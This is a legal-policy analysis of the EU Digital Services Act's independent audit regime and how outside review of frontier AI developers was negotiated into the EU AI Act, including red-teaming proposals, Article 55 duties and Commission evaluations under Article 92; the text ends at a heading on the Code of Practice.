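# The Digital Services Act audit and outside review of frontier AI developers in EU and US law

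## How the Digital Services Act audit works

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Under one of these duties, set out in Article 37, the company behind each such service must pay an independent auditor to judge, at least once a year, whether the company complies with the law.

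The audit duty took effect in 2023. Since then, lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have written or proposed rules for outsiders to check the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these rules resemble Article 37, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the DSA audit shaped them. Any annual audit needs an auditor, a fee and a report, so two laws can look alike even if neither drafter has read the other's law.

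### Three kinds of outside check

Outside review of an AI developer can mean a compliance audit, an external model evaluation or a regulator's evaluation. The DSA audit is a compliance audit, in which an outside party judges whether a company has met its legal duties or followed its own published framework.

In an external model evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test its capabilities, risks or safeguards. They might check whether the model can help a novice plan a cyberattack, or how easily a user can get around its refusals. They report their findings about the model and need not assess it against a legal standard. In a regulator's evaluation, a public authority orders and runs the examination, using its own staff or experts it appoints.

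A compliance audit and an evaluation of the model itself can give different results. A developer may pass the audit by fully following a weak safety framework, even though its model is dangerous. Another developer may fail because it never filed a report that the law requires, even if every evaluator finds its model harmless. A legislature that replaces one kind of check with the other therefore changes what the public learns, even if the word "independent" appears in both versions.

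The DSA provides for both a compliance audit and an evaluation by the regulator. Under Article 69, the Commission may inspect a platform's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and demand explanations of its algorithms. Under Article 72, it may order access to databases and algorithms and appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. An accountancy firm can therefore work for a platform as an Article 37 auditor or assist the Commission as an appointed expert. Article 75 combines audit and evaluation when the Commission finds that a very large service has broken one of the special duties for services of its size. The service must then draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of the remedy, with named auditors and a stated method, and the Commission decides whether the plan is good enough.

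The DSA does not provide separately for external model evaluation. The closest equivalent is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the binding secondary legislation that fills in the details of Article 37. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the operative articles, discuss how to audit "applications based on large-scale language models, such as chat functionalities", and list adversarial testing and simulated environments among the possible methods. These techniques are familiar from AI evaluation, but the auditor uses them to gather evidence on whether a platform has met its duties, and examines the model only as far as that requires.

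### One audit from designation to publication

The duties for very large services apply four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service has been designated, and the first audited period starts then. Under the delegated regulation, the auditor must finish the first report within a year of the start of that period. Each later period begins where the previous one ended. The first report published by the social network X (2024) covers 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024, and the second, from X (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. Designation depends on a service's size, not its technology, so a service such as ChatGPT can come under the same audit duty.

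The scope is wide. The auditor assesses every applicable obligation in Chapter III of the DSA, from clear terms and conditions and a working channel for reporting illegal content to the public archive of advertisements and the option of a feed without profiling. The platform's voluntary commitments count too, if it made them under one of the DSA's codes of conduct or crisis protocols. The most open-ended obligations are in Articles 34 and 35. They require the company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service each year and to put "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in place against them. The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. (The EU AI Act has its own tier of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", so the phrase occurs in both laws.)

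Because Article 37 is part of Chapter III, the audit also covers the platform's audit duties. Each year's auditor checks whether the platform met those duties the year before and whether it is cooperating with the current audit. A firm that also did the previous audit must explain in its report how it kept its judgement objective.

#### Choosing and paying the auditor

The platform selects the auditor and pays for the audit. Before choosing a firm, it must check that the firm has expertise in risk management, technical competence, a record of objectivity and professional ethics, and no conflict of interest. Several firms may share the work or subcontract parts of it, which lets a specialist in recommender algorithms work with a generalist audit firm. Each firm must be independent, but the firms may meet the expertise requirements together. Neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation creates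 a licence for auditors or lets a regulator veto the platform's choice.

On independence, Article 37(3) has a general ban on conflicts of interest and three specific rules:

- In the 12 months before the audit begins, the firm must not have provided non-audit services related to the matters audited, either to the provider or to any legal person connected to it. It must also commit itself to providing none in the 12 months after the audit is complete.
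- The firm must not have provided Article 37 audits to the provider and any connected legal person for longer than 10 consecutive years.
- The firm must not perform the audit for fees that are contingent on its result.

The words "related to the matters audited" narrow the first rule considerably. In recital 8 of the delegated regulation, the Commission gives examples of services the rule covers, such as advice on internal controls, software development, subcontracted content moderation, and even a one-off outside test of a moderation system's performance. Under the same recital, a firm that has audited the company's financial accounts may still take the job. The ten-year limit likewise applies only to audits under Article 37, so a firm's earlier years as financial auditor do not count toward it.

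#### Access and the written agreement

The company and its auditor then sign an agreement that lists every obligation in scope, each firm's responsibilities, the timetable, the procedure for requesting data and how disputes will be settled. They must annex the agreement to the audit report, so readers can see what the auditor agreed to do. Occasionally the agreement also states what the auditor will not do.

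Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls for each obligation, the benchmarks it uses to measure its compliance, any risk analysis it has done, and an explanation of its relevant algorithms and how they interact. During the audit, it must give access "without undue delay" to all the data the auditor needs, including personal data, and to IT systems, testing environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. The Commission also expects the platform to supply people who can operate the test environment and explain what it does. Article 37(2) forbids the platform from hampering or unduly influencing the audit, and recital 11 of the delegated regulation extends this to contract terms or incentives that would steer the auditor's choice of method.

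#### Audit risk

The auditor first estimates the "audit risk", which the European Commission defines as the risk of an incorrect opinion or conclusion about the platform's compliance. The Commission divides it into inherent, control and detection risk. A platform's duty to confirm to users that their notices of illegal content have arrived illustrates all three. Inherent risk comes from the service and the duty themselves. For example, a platform that takes notices through many interfaces and in many languages has more ways to fail. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own controls fail to catch a misstatement, as when an internal dashboard counts a confirmation as sent although it never went out. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses the misstatement, perhaps because it sampled only a week with few notices.

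The auditor has to make this analysis separately for each obligation before choosing its methods, and update it as evidence comes in. It can do little about the platform's inherent risk or about controls that were weak during the audited period, but it can lower detection risk by taking larger samples or running more tests. How much work it does on each obligation therefore depends on its estimate of the risk.

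The auditor aims for a "reasonable level of assurance", which the delegated regulation defines as high but not absolute. The auditor must have sufficient and appropriate evidence to assert whether the platform complies.

#### Testing each obligation

For each obligation, the auditor sets criteria and a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would reasonably affect the conclusion. The criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks, which is practical because words in the DSA such as "timely" need a number before anyone can check them. The risk is that an auditor who simply adopts those benchmarks will be checking the company against its own interpretation of the law.

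Article 10 of the delegated regulation sets the minimum work for an audit. For every obligation, the auditor must test and analyse the internal controls and carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which means assessing information to infer whether the company complied. The auditor has to test compliance directly only where it has reasonable doubts or judges such tests necessary. These tests are measurements and experiments, including experiments on algorithms. Doubts can arise from the auditor's scepticism, from outside indications such as Commission guidance, or from events during the audit. Recital 30 goes further and calls for methods for algorithmic systems to include tests, without mentioning doubts, but recitals do not bind in the way that articles do.

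The Commission added specific instructions for auditing the systemic-risk duties. The auditor must analyse how the platform identified and weighed each risk, what sources it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also analyse whether the risks were "appropriately identified" and whether the mitigation measures are effective, comparing the situation before and after the measures were introduced. The audit therefore covers both procedure and substance, although far more of the instructions concern procedure.

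#### The opinion

The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. "Positive with comments" still means that the company complied. The comments may concern its benchmarks, or improvements that would not alter the conclusion. The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the legal obligations, which uses the same scale and equals the worst single conclusion, so one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Each code of conduct and crisis protocol gets a separate opinion, so breaking a voluntary commitment does not affect the overall opinion on the legal obligations.

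When the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way, Article 37(5) requires the report to explain which elements the auditor could not audit and why.

#### The company's answer, and publication

An auditor who gives anything other than an unqualified "positive" opinion must include operational recommendations and a recommended timeframe. Within one month of receiving them, the company must adopt an audit implementation report setting out the measures it will take. It may decline a recommendation, but it must then explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance. This explanation becomes public.

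The company sends the audit report to the European Commission and to its national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, without undue delay on completion. Under Article 42(4), it must publish the audit report, the implementation report, the results of its own risk assessment and its mitigation measures within three months of receiving the audit report. Because these documents are published together, readers can compare the company's account of its risks with the auditor's. In the explanatory memorandum to the delegated regulation, the Commission expected the published reports to give the public "a comparative basis" for scrutiny.

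Companies may redact the reports on four grounds: confidential information, significant security vulnerabilities in the service, public security, and harm to users. They must give the regulators a statement of reasons. In its questions and answers on the reports, the European Commission says that redactions should be exceptional and visibly marked, that a company cannot claim confidentiality for a whole risk assessment, and that an unjustified redaction may itself infringe the DSA.

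#### Fines

A negative opinion has no automatic legal effect. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties for very large services, and it must make its own finding of non-compliance after hearing the company. It may then fine the company up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover if the infringement was intentional or negligent. Failing to have the audit done also counts as an infringement. The Commission may also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income for each day of delay, to make a company obey its decisions.

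The auditor faces much lighter penalties. Article 67 lets the Commission demand information from audit organisations, among others. Under Article 74(2), anyone covered by Article 67 who gives false, incomplete or misleading answers, or ignores a binding request, can be fined up to 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover. Article 74(2) sets no fine for a careless audit, so an auditor that examined too little but reported honestly on what it saw can't be fined under it.

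#### The first reports

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of the first round of audits and found it "not very ambitious". Auditors from the Big Four accounting firms skipped obligations that the Commission was already investigating; for Facebook, EY left out the systemic-risk duties. EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the words of the law and added management's definitions where these existed. In several audits, the firms disclaimed any opinion on the design of the algorithms. FTI Consulting, which audited X, examined risk assessment while an investigation was open and reported failings, but the report that X published omits obligations for which there was too little evidence to reach any level of assurance. KPMG (2026) sees audit outcomes steadily improving, but KPMG sells these audits, and better outcomes could reflect better compliance or more lenient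 auditing. A team that includes Branislav Pecher and Ivan Srba (2026) examined selected reports on algorithm-related duties and writes that little is known about current auditing practice or its effectiveness.

### Nine design features

The audit process involves nine choices that any law on outside review has to make or leave open. Each of the DSA's choices can be compared with what another legislature might do.

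1. Who hires and pays. The platform does both, and no public body licenses or approves the auditor. A legislature worried about captive auditors could have the regulator appoint them, or admit only firms on an official register.

2. What is audited. The DSA audit covers legal duties first and voluntary commitments second. A law can instead send the auditor to check a developer against its own published framework, in which case the company has written the standard it has to meet.

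3. Independence. The DSA has the 12-month rule on either side of the audit, the limit of ten consecutive years and the ban on contingent fees. A statute that merely calls for an "independent" auditor leaves all of this to the contract or to later rules.

4. Access. The DSA auditor may see all relevant data, and may enter premises, question staff and use test environments. For an AI developer the counterpart would be the model itself, the records of its training and testing, and the people who did the work.

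5. Method and level of assurance. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on every obligation, after an analysis of audit risk. Other laws might accept a lower level of assurance, refer to industry best practice, or name no standard at all.

6. Form of the verdict. The DSA has three grades, and the worst conclusion decides the overall opinion. The alternative is a narrative report, which can carry more nuance and gives a reader less to hold the company to.

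7. Duty to respond. The company has one month to accept each recommendation or justify its refusal. Without such a duty, a critical report can sit unanswered.

8. Publication. The public gets the full report within three months, with redactions that the company must justify. A law can also settle for a summary, or send the report only to a regulator.

9. Sanctions. The company risks up to 6% of turnover. The auditor risks up to 1%, and only for failures over information or inspection. Liability for negligent auditing would be a departure from the DSA.

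The features depend on one another. Publishing the audit is less useful if the auditor had poor access, and a strict verdict means less if the company drafted the criteria. A later law can therefore match the DSA on seven or eight of the nine features and still produce a very different audit.

### Telling borrowing from resemblance

Four kinds of evidence could show that a later law borrowed from the DSA audit. The clearest is a citation to the audit in the law's text, recitals or findings. A general citation to the DSA is not enough, because two EU digital laws may well cite each other to settle which one applies where they overlap, and that shows only that the drafters knew the other law existed.

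A drafter's statement can be just as good, particularly if it dates from the time of drafting and names the provision. Recollections offered years later deserve more caution, because by then the drafter may want to take credit for the DSA or distance themselves from it.

Documents in the drafting record, such as impact assessments, committee analyses, amendments with their justifications, and submissions from outside groups, are another source of evidence, but they vary greatly in what they prove. A committee analysis that presents Article 37 as the model for a clause is close to proof that the clause was based on it. A letter from a campaign group recommending Article 37 shows that the idea reached the drafters, but not whether they adopted it.

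The fourth kind of evidence is shared wording, which counts only if it is distinctive. "Independent", "annual" and "conflict of interest" are common in audit rules. "Positive with comments", "audit implementation report" and the pairing of "operational recommendations" with a one-month deadline for a reply are distinctive, and an AI law that contained any of them would be hard to explain without the DSA. The rule that the worst conclusion decides the opinion appears only in the delegated regulation, which the Commission adopted in October 2023, a year after the DSA. An AI law with that rule would suggest that its drafter had read the regulation.

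The same evidence can also show that drafters studied the DSA audit and rejected parts of it, which would still be a form of influence. If none of the four kinds of evidence turns up, the link is unproven rather than disproven, because drafters may have read Article 37 without leaving a record of it.

#### The financial audit as a rival ancestor

Financial auditing rules, which are older than the DSA, could also explain many of the nine features. Companies have long hired and paid outside accountants to examine their annual accounts and give an opinion on them. Rules for these auditors have banned them from selling consultancy to audit clients, limited how long they may stay with a client, and banned contingent fees. An American legislator who wanted an annual independent audit of AI companies could have taken all of these rules from US company law.

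The DSA audit also derives from financial auditing. The delegated regulation defines terms from accountancy, including misstatement, materiality, inherent risk, control risk, detection risk and reasonable assurance. Its recitals add professional scepticism, and recital 8 keeps financial auditors eligible. Holznagel found that most of the first reports came from the Big Four accounting firms. EY presented its findings in an "Assurance Report of Independent Accountants". The second report from X opens with an "Independent Service Auditor's Report" and a "Management Statement", headings familiar to accountants.

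So if a later AI law matches the DSA on who pays, on independence or on reasonable assurance, that is weak evidence that its drafters copied the DSA, because both laws may have drawn on financial auditing. Matches on features where the DSA differs from financial auditing are stronger evidence. The DSA auditor judges compliance with legal duties, some as broad as protecting civic discourse, rather than examining figures as a financial auditor does. The DSA auditor can give an opinion of "positive with comments", a grade that financial audits don't use. Publishing a response to each recommendation, and releasing the audit and risk assessment together, are also closer to regulatory practice than to accounting.

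Financial auditors hold licences and answer to professional oversight bodies, but Article 37 creates neither a licence nor an oversight body for DSA auditors. A later law that provided for licensed or registered AI auditors would, on this point, be closer to financial auditing than to the DSA.

#### What drafters could have known, and when

The first audit reports became public in late 2024. According to the European Commission, the reports for the first 19 designated services were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, and the companies then had up to three months to publish them. On 26 November 2024 the Commission announced that the 19 services must now release them, as Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024) recorded.

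Anyone drafting a law before then could copy the design of the DSA audit but had no results to learn from. The Commission and the national regulators had a small head start, because companies had to send them each report on completion, and officials could have been reading the first ones by September. Legislators in the United States were not sent the reports. From 2025 onwards, anyone drafting an audit clause could look up how auditors had handled an open investigation, or an algorithm they did not want to vouch for, and decide whether to write the clause differently.

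## The EU AI Act: outside review in the negotiations and the final text

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, began as a law on product safety. The Commission's April 2021 proposal placed the main duties on companies that build AI systems for risky uses, such as screening job applicants. The companies that train the underlying models had to do little beyond cooperating. Most makers of high-risk systems could assess their own compliance, but some had to go to a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The drafters could therefore build on a form of outside review much older than the DSA audit.

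The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, only days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament had more time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. It required them to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) notes that developers also had to involve independent experts in this work and document any risks they could not remove.

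Parliament listed the experts only as an example of an appropriate method, after the words "such as", so a developer could have argued that thorough internal testing was enough. Parliament also did not specify who would choose the experts, what access they would have or whether anyone outside the company would see their findings.

### The Spanish presidency asks for red-teaming and audits

Parliament, Council and Commission settle EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it had to find a text on foundation models that both Parliament and the national governments could accept. It set out its first ideas on 17 October in a note to the member states' ambassadors (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

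The presidency wanted basic transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for two groups. "Very capable foundation models" were those with capabilities beyond the state of the art, and the presidency used the computing power used in training as a proxy for capability. "General purpose AI systems at scale" were those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, though both figures were still provisional and in square brackets.

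For very capable models, the presidency proposed both external red-teaming and audits. In the red-teaming, vetted outsiders would attack a model to find its weaknesses, both before release and after any retraining, and the results would go to a new AI Office. After release, the Office would organise "regular compliance controls" and have independent auditors or researchers carry them out. The presidency proposed external red-teaming and compliance controls for systems at scale too.

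The presidency cited the DSA but did not mention its audit. It wanted to model the "vetted red-testers" on the DSA's trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations. Platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. National regulators award trusted flagger status. The AI Office would have awarded the equivalent status to red-testers and kept a register from which developers could choose. The presidency also pointed to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission body that supports DSA enforcement, as an example of how to host the Office. The presidency gave no source for its figure of 45 million users, but this is the DSA's threshold for very large services.

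The presidency clearly had the DSA in mind when it wrote the note, and the Commission adopted its detailed rules for the DSA audit in the same month. Yet the auditor it proposed had little in common with an Article 37 auditor. The AI Office would have organised the audit, whereas a platform hires its own auditor under the DSA. The auditor would have checked only the transparency duties, not the developer's assessment of systemic risk. Checking a platform's assessment of systemic risk is the most demanding part of a DSA audit. The presidency proposed no level of assurance, graded opinion or published report, but it wanted the Office to define "audit procedures and modalities", so some of these might have come later.

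### Google's objections

In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a non-paper (informal position document) from October 2023, Google asked negotiators to drop the tier for systems at scale. It considered computing power, training data and user numbers poor measures of risk, and argued that requiring external testing before and after market release, regardless of the identified risk, would make the framework unworkable.

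Google welcomed red-teaming in general but called a universal duty to use outside testers "disproportionate". The industry had no settled standards for how much access testers should have, which weaknesses they should look for or how they should disclose what they found. Google also had "substantial concerns" about whether there were enough qualified people to do the work. It feared that individual testers would see the confidential information of several competing companies, and that wide disclosure of a model's weaknesses would put the public at risk. It offered instead to disclose red-teaming methods and procedures, but not the results.

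The danger from wide disclosure was smaller than Google suggested, because the presidency wanted the results to go to the AI Office and did not propose to publish them. Accountancy firms also work for competing clients, and they usually deal with this through duties of confidentiality. The shortage of testers was harder to solve in 2023. A register could identify qualified people but not train new ones, and a legal duty that nobody can carry out properly tends to produce superficial tests.

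Google based its position on audits on product-safety law, under which companies assess themselves and regulators check the assessments. It wanted to keep that arrangement unless there was "a concrete risk", and claimed that foundation models "of any capability" posed none. Instead, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts. Google also argued that testing a model's performance is better than measuring its computing power, and compared such tests to crash tests for cars. The comparison doesn't support self-assessment, because in the EU a national authority has to approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it.

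### The case for outside checks

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, also argued from product safety but came to the opposite conclusion. Its *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) asked for notified bodies to assess every foundation model before release, supported by accredited auditors with full access to the model's programming interface and to data. It compared these models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States, which are also novel and complex and can do severe harm. The developer would have to prove that its model was safe.

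The institute claimed that a company's self-assessments, and audits by firms it hires, are of lower quality than accredited third-party or government audits. It cited a review of research on the independence of financial auditors and a study of how competition for customers corrupts business practices. Neither is about AI, so they are better evidence for a general suspicion of auditors who depend on their clients than for any claim about testing models. The same suspicion would apply to the auditors that platforms hire under Article 37 of the DSA, and the institute wanted something stricter. It cited the DSA only as a precedent for giving vetted researchers access to models for red-teaming.

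It also called for inspection to continue after release. Volkswagen's emissions scandal had shown that a company can prepare for a single test, and a model can change after its test when its developer updates it or customers retrain it.

Google and the institute disagreed most deeply about whether a model without a fixed purpose can be risky in itself. Google argued that risk came from how a model was used, so the law should reserve its heavy duties for high-risk applications. The institute replied, in effect, that an error in the model spreads to every product other companies build on it, and that the model has to be checked where it is developed because thousands of those companies can't examine it themselves.

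Some European AI companies did not side with Google. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) was a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. They rejected the computing threshold, complained about bureaucracy and found the plan for vetted testers unclear. But they proposed that closed models, whose developers do not publish the model and its risk documentation, should undergo external red-teaming before release and compliance checks by independent auditors afterwards. Open models would be exempt from both. The proposal would have put the cost on competitors with closed models, but it also suggests that these firms thought outside testing was possible.

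### How the mandatory checks disappeared

The presidency soon changed its plan, and on 7 November it proposed that the Commission alone should supervise foundation models and be able to demand access to them. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the plan provided for adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models by "internal or qualified external red teams". The word "internal" was new and meant that a test no longer had to involve an outsider.

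France, Germany and Italy then came out against the tiers, as Agence Europe reported ahead of a meeting of governments on 23 November. The three countries wanted what Stanford CRFM (2023), Stanford University's research centre on foundation models, describes as "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

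By 28 November the presidency had a full legal text, which it sent to the ambassadors in a note also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The text now used the term "general-purpose AI models" and dropped both the duty to use external red-testers and the regular audits. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against cyberattack and help to draw up codes of practice. They could show compliance by following an approved code. The only remaining mention of external testing was in an annex on technical documentation, which required developers to describe any "internal and/or external" adversarial testing they had done.

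The presidency described these provisions as "only very limited obligations". In its note, it gave no reason for dropping the audits, but the sequence of events suggests that it did so to win over the three governments. Google had asked for a code of practice and for freedom to test internally, and the new text included both. This doesn't prove that Google's paper had any effect, because the three governments were pushing in the same direction with much more power. Google also failed to get the computing threshold removed. In this text, the threshold was 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer carries out in training.

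The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. They lowered the threshold for the top tier to 10^25 operations, which brought more models into it. The November text had required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final version limits this duty to models with systemic risk and adds adversarial testing. The negotiators did not restore the requirement that an outsider do the testing.

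### What the final Act took from the DSA

Kutterer sees the DSA's tiered structure in the final AI Act. The DSA imposes basic duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act likewise imposes transparency duties for nearly all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, as very large platforms must under the DSA. Kutterer also attributes the Act's reliance on a code of practice to experience with such codes under the DSA.

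The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. The DSA's top tier depends on a service's number of users, whereas the AI Act's definition depends on what a model can do. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, if those risks have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Kutterer finds this close to circular. Most of the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, such as disinformation and biased output, had already appeared in smaller models, so it is unclear which of them would be specific to advanced ones. She adds that there is no common method for measuring systemic risk. An outside reviewer would face the same difficulty, because they would have to decide which risks count before judging whether a developer has dealt with them.

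Unlike the DSA, the Act gives companies a procedure for contesting their place in the top tier. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may include in the notice arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier. A platform designated under the DSA must challenge its designation in court. Kutterer traces the AI Act's procedure to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, which lets a company contest its "gatekeeper" status in the same way. She suggests that the drafters included the procedure because so little was known about the risks of highly capable models.

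Kutterer's parallels between the two laws cover the tiers, systemic risk and the codes, but not the audit. The drafters of the AI Act took over the code from the DSA without the outside check on it. The DSA auditor also checks a platform's commitments under a code of conduct, whereas under the AI Act the AI Office monitors whether developers follow the code, and no independent auditor has to. Kutterer warns that relying on the participants' own reports could slow progress under the code.

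### What developers must do under Article 55

Article 55 contains the duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
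- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of these duties requires a developer to involve an outsider. Recital 114 comes closest, calling for adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", but a recital creates no duty, and this one allows either internal or external testing. A developer that tests only with its own staff can therefore comply with Article 55 if the tests are good enough. The annex on technical documentation keeps the November wording, so a developer must describe any external tests it has run, and the AI Office can ask for the description.

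Developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer who follows neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The legislature thus left the people drafting the Code of Practice to decide when a developer needs an outside evaluator.

### Article 92: evaluation by the Commission

Article 92 of the Act provides for outside review, but the regulator decides when to use it. According to the text published by the European Commission, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents and information the Office has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises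 the Office. In both cases, the Office must first consult the board of member-state representatives.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If an evaluation leads to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

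Article 92 originated in the presidency's October plan, under which the AI Office would carry out compliance controls and could "involve independent auditors or experts". The Council of the European Union's November text instead gave the Office the power to conduct "ex-post evaluations" with appointed experts, and no longer mentioned auditors or used the word "regular". The final version dropped "ex-post" and added source code to the forms of access. These changes expanded the power somewhat in the last days of the negotiations, but its use remained optional.

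#### Closer to the DSA's supervisors than to its auditors

Article 92 is much closer to the Commission's own powers under Articles 69 and 72 of the DSA than to the audit in Article 37. The AI Office decides whether to conduct an evaluation under Article 92, just as the Commission decides whether to carry out an inspection under Article 69 or order access under Article 72. The DSA audit takes place every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Article 72 also lets the Commission appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it, which is close to the wording of the presidency's October plan.

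Shared wording in the drafting history is stronger evidence. The November text has an article titled "Monitoring actions", the same title as Article 72 of the DSA. Under both articles, the authority "may take the necessary actions to monitor the effective implementation and compliance" with the regulation. Two drafters are unlikely to have written that sentence independently, and it remains almost unchanged in Article 89 of the AI Act.

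The drafters could have copied the wording from elsewhere, however. The DMA has a very similar provision on monitoring, and the rules on requests for information in all three laws repeat wording from the EU's competition regulation of 2003. The similarities show that the AI Act's supervision chapter belongs to a family of Commission enforcement powers that includes the DSA's. The shared title makes the DSA the most likely direct source for the monitoring article, but nothing similar connects the AI Act to Article 37 of the DSA.

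Commission officials can inspect a platform's premises under Article 69 of the DSA, but Article 92 of the AI Act gives them no right to enter a developer's. The AI Act does give outside experts a larger role. Under the DSA, experts help the Commission check a company's compliance, whereas the AI Act's experts can carry out an entire evaluation and may examine a model's dangers even if nobody suspects that its developer has broken a rule. Article 92 therefore provides for external model evaluation, which the DSA lacks, as part of a regulator's evaluation.

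Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, supplies misleading information, ignores a requested measure or denies access for an evaluation. The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of turnover for breaking its main duties but only 1% for refusing an inspection or failing to give access to algorithms, so an AI developer can face a larger fine than a platform for obstructing the Commission.

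### Who the Commission can appoint

Experts appointed under Article 92 must meet the criteria for members of the scientific panel, according to Better Regulation's copy of the article. *Article 68* requires expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The experts may come from the panel, but they don't have to.

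The independence rule is broader than the DSA's in one respect. An Article 37 auditor may earn money from the audited company's competitors, but an expert under the AI Act must be independent of every AI provider. This helps address Google's concern about testers who work for several competitors, but it also worsens the shortage of testers, because many people who know how to evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Panel members need not depend on developers for their fees. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, they should be paid adequately for tasks that the AI Office requests, at rates set under the Commission's own rules.

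Article 92(6) requires the Commission to adopt further rules on how evaluations work and how it selects the experts. The Commission has done so in an implementing regulation, which also covers the procedure for fines. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Under the Act as first adopted, the Commission could use its powers of evaluation and its power to fine developers from 2 August 2026, eight days earlier.

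The regulation sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects and appoints experts. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes the consultation draft, which covers criteria for the experts' independence, an open selection, and access to model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), source code and infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's broad access powers and proposed seven improvements. An open selection by the Commission would differ sharply from the DSA, under which platforms choose their own auditors.

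The Commission also keeps its own experts separate from the external evaluators whom developers may need under the Code of Practice. When it invited specialists to a workshop on those evaluators' qualifications, it said the event would not cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for the experts the Commission appoints itself.

### The nine features in the AI Act

Only Article 92 of the Act requires that outsiders be able to examine a general-purpose model if the authority asks, so the table compares it with Article 37 of the DSA. The table does not cover the Code of Practice.

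| Feature | AI Act | Compared with Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The Commission appoints any outside experts | Changed |
| What is reviewed | The developer's compliance, or the systemic risks of the model | Changed: legal duties kept, model evaluation added |
| Independence | Experts must be independent of all AI providers; the Act has no 12-month rule, ten-year limit or ban on contingent fees | Changed |
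| Access | The model, through its interface or other technical means, including source code; Article 92 gives no right to enter premises | Changed |
| Method and assurance | The developer's own tests must reflect the state of the art; outside review has no required level of assurance | Absent |
| Form of the verdict | No graded opinion | Absent |
| Duty to respond | The developer need not answer recommendations, but the Commission can request measures | Absent; the regulator's powers take its place |
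| Publication | No duty to publish an evaluation | Absent |
| Sanctions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for the developer; no specific fine for the experts | Kept for the company, with a lower maximum |

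## The Code of Practice: external evaluation, draft by draft

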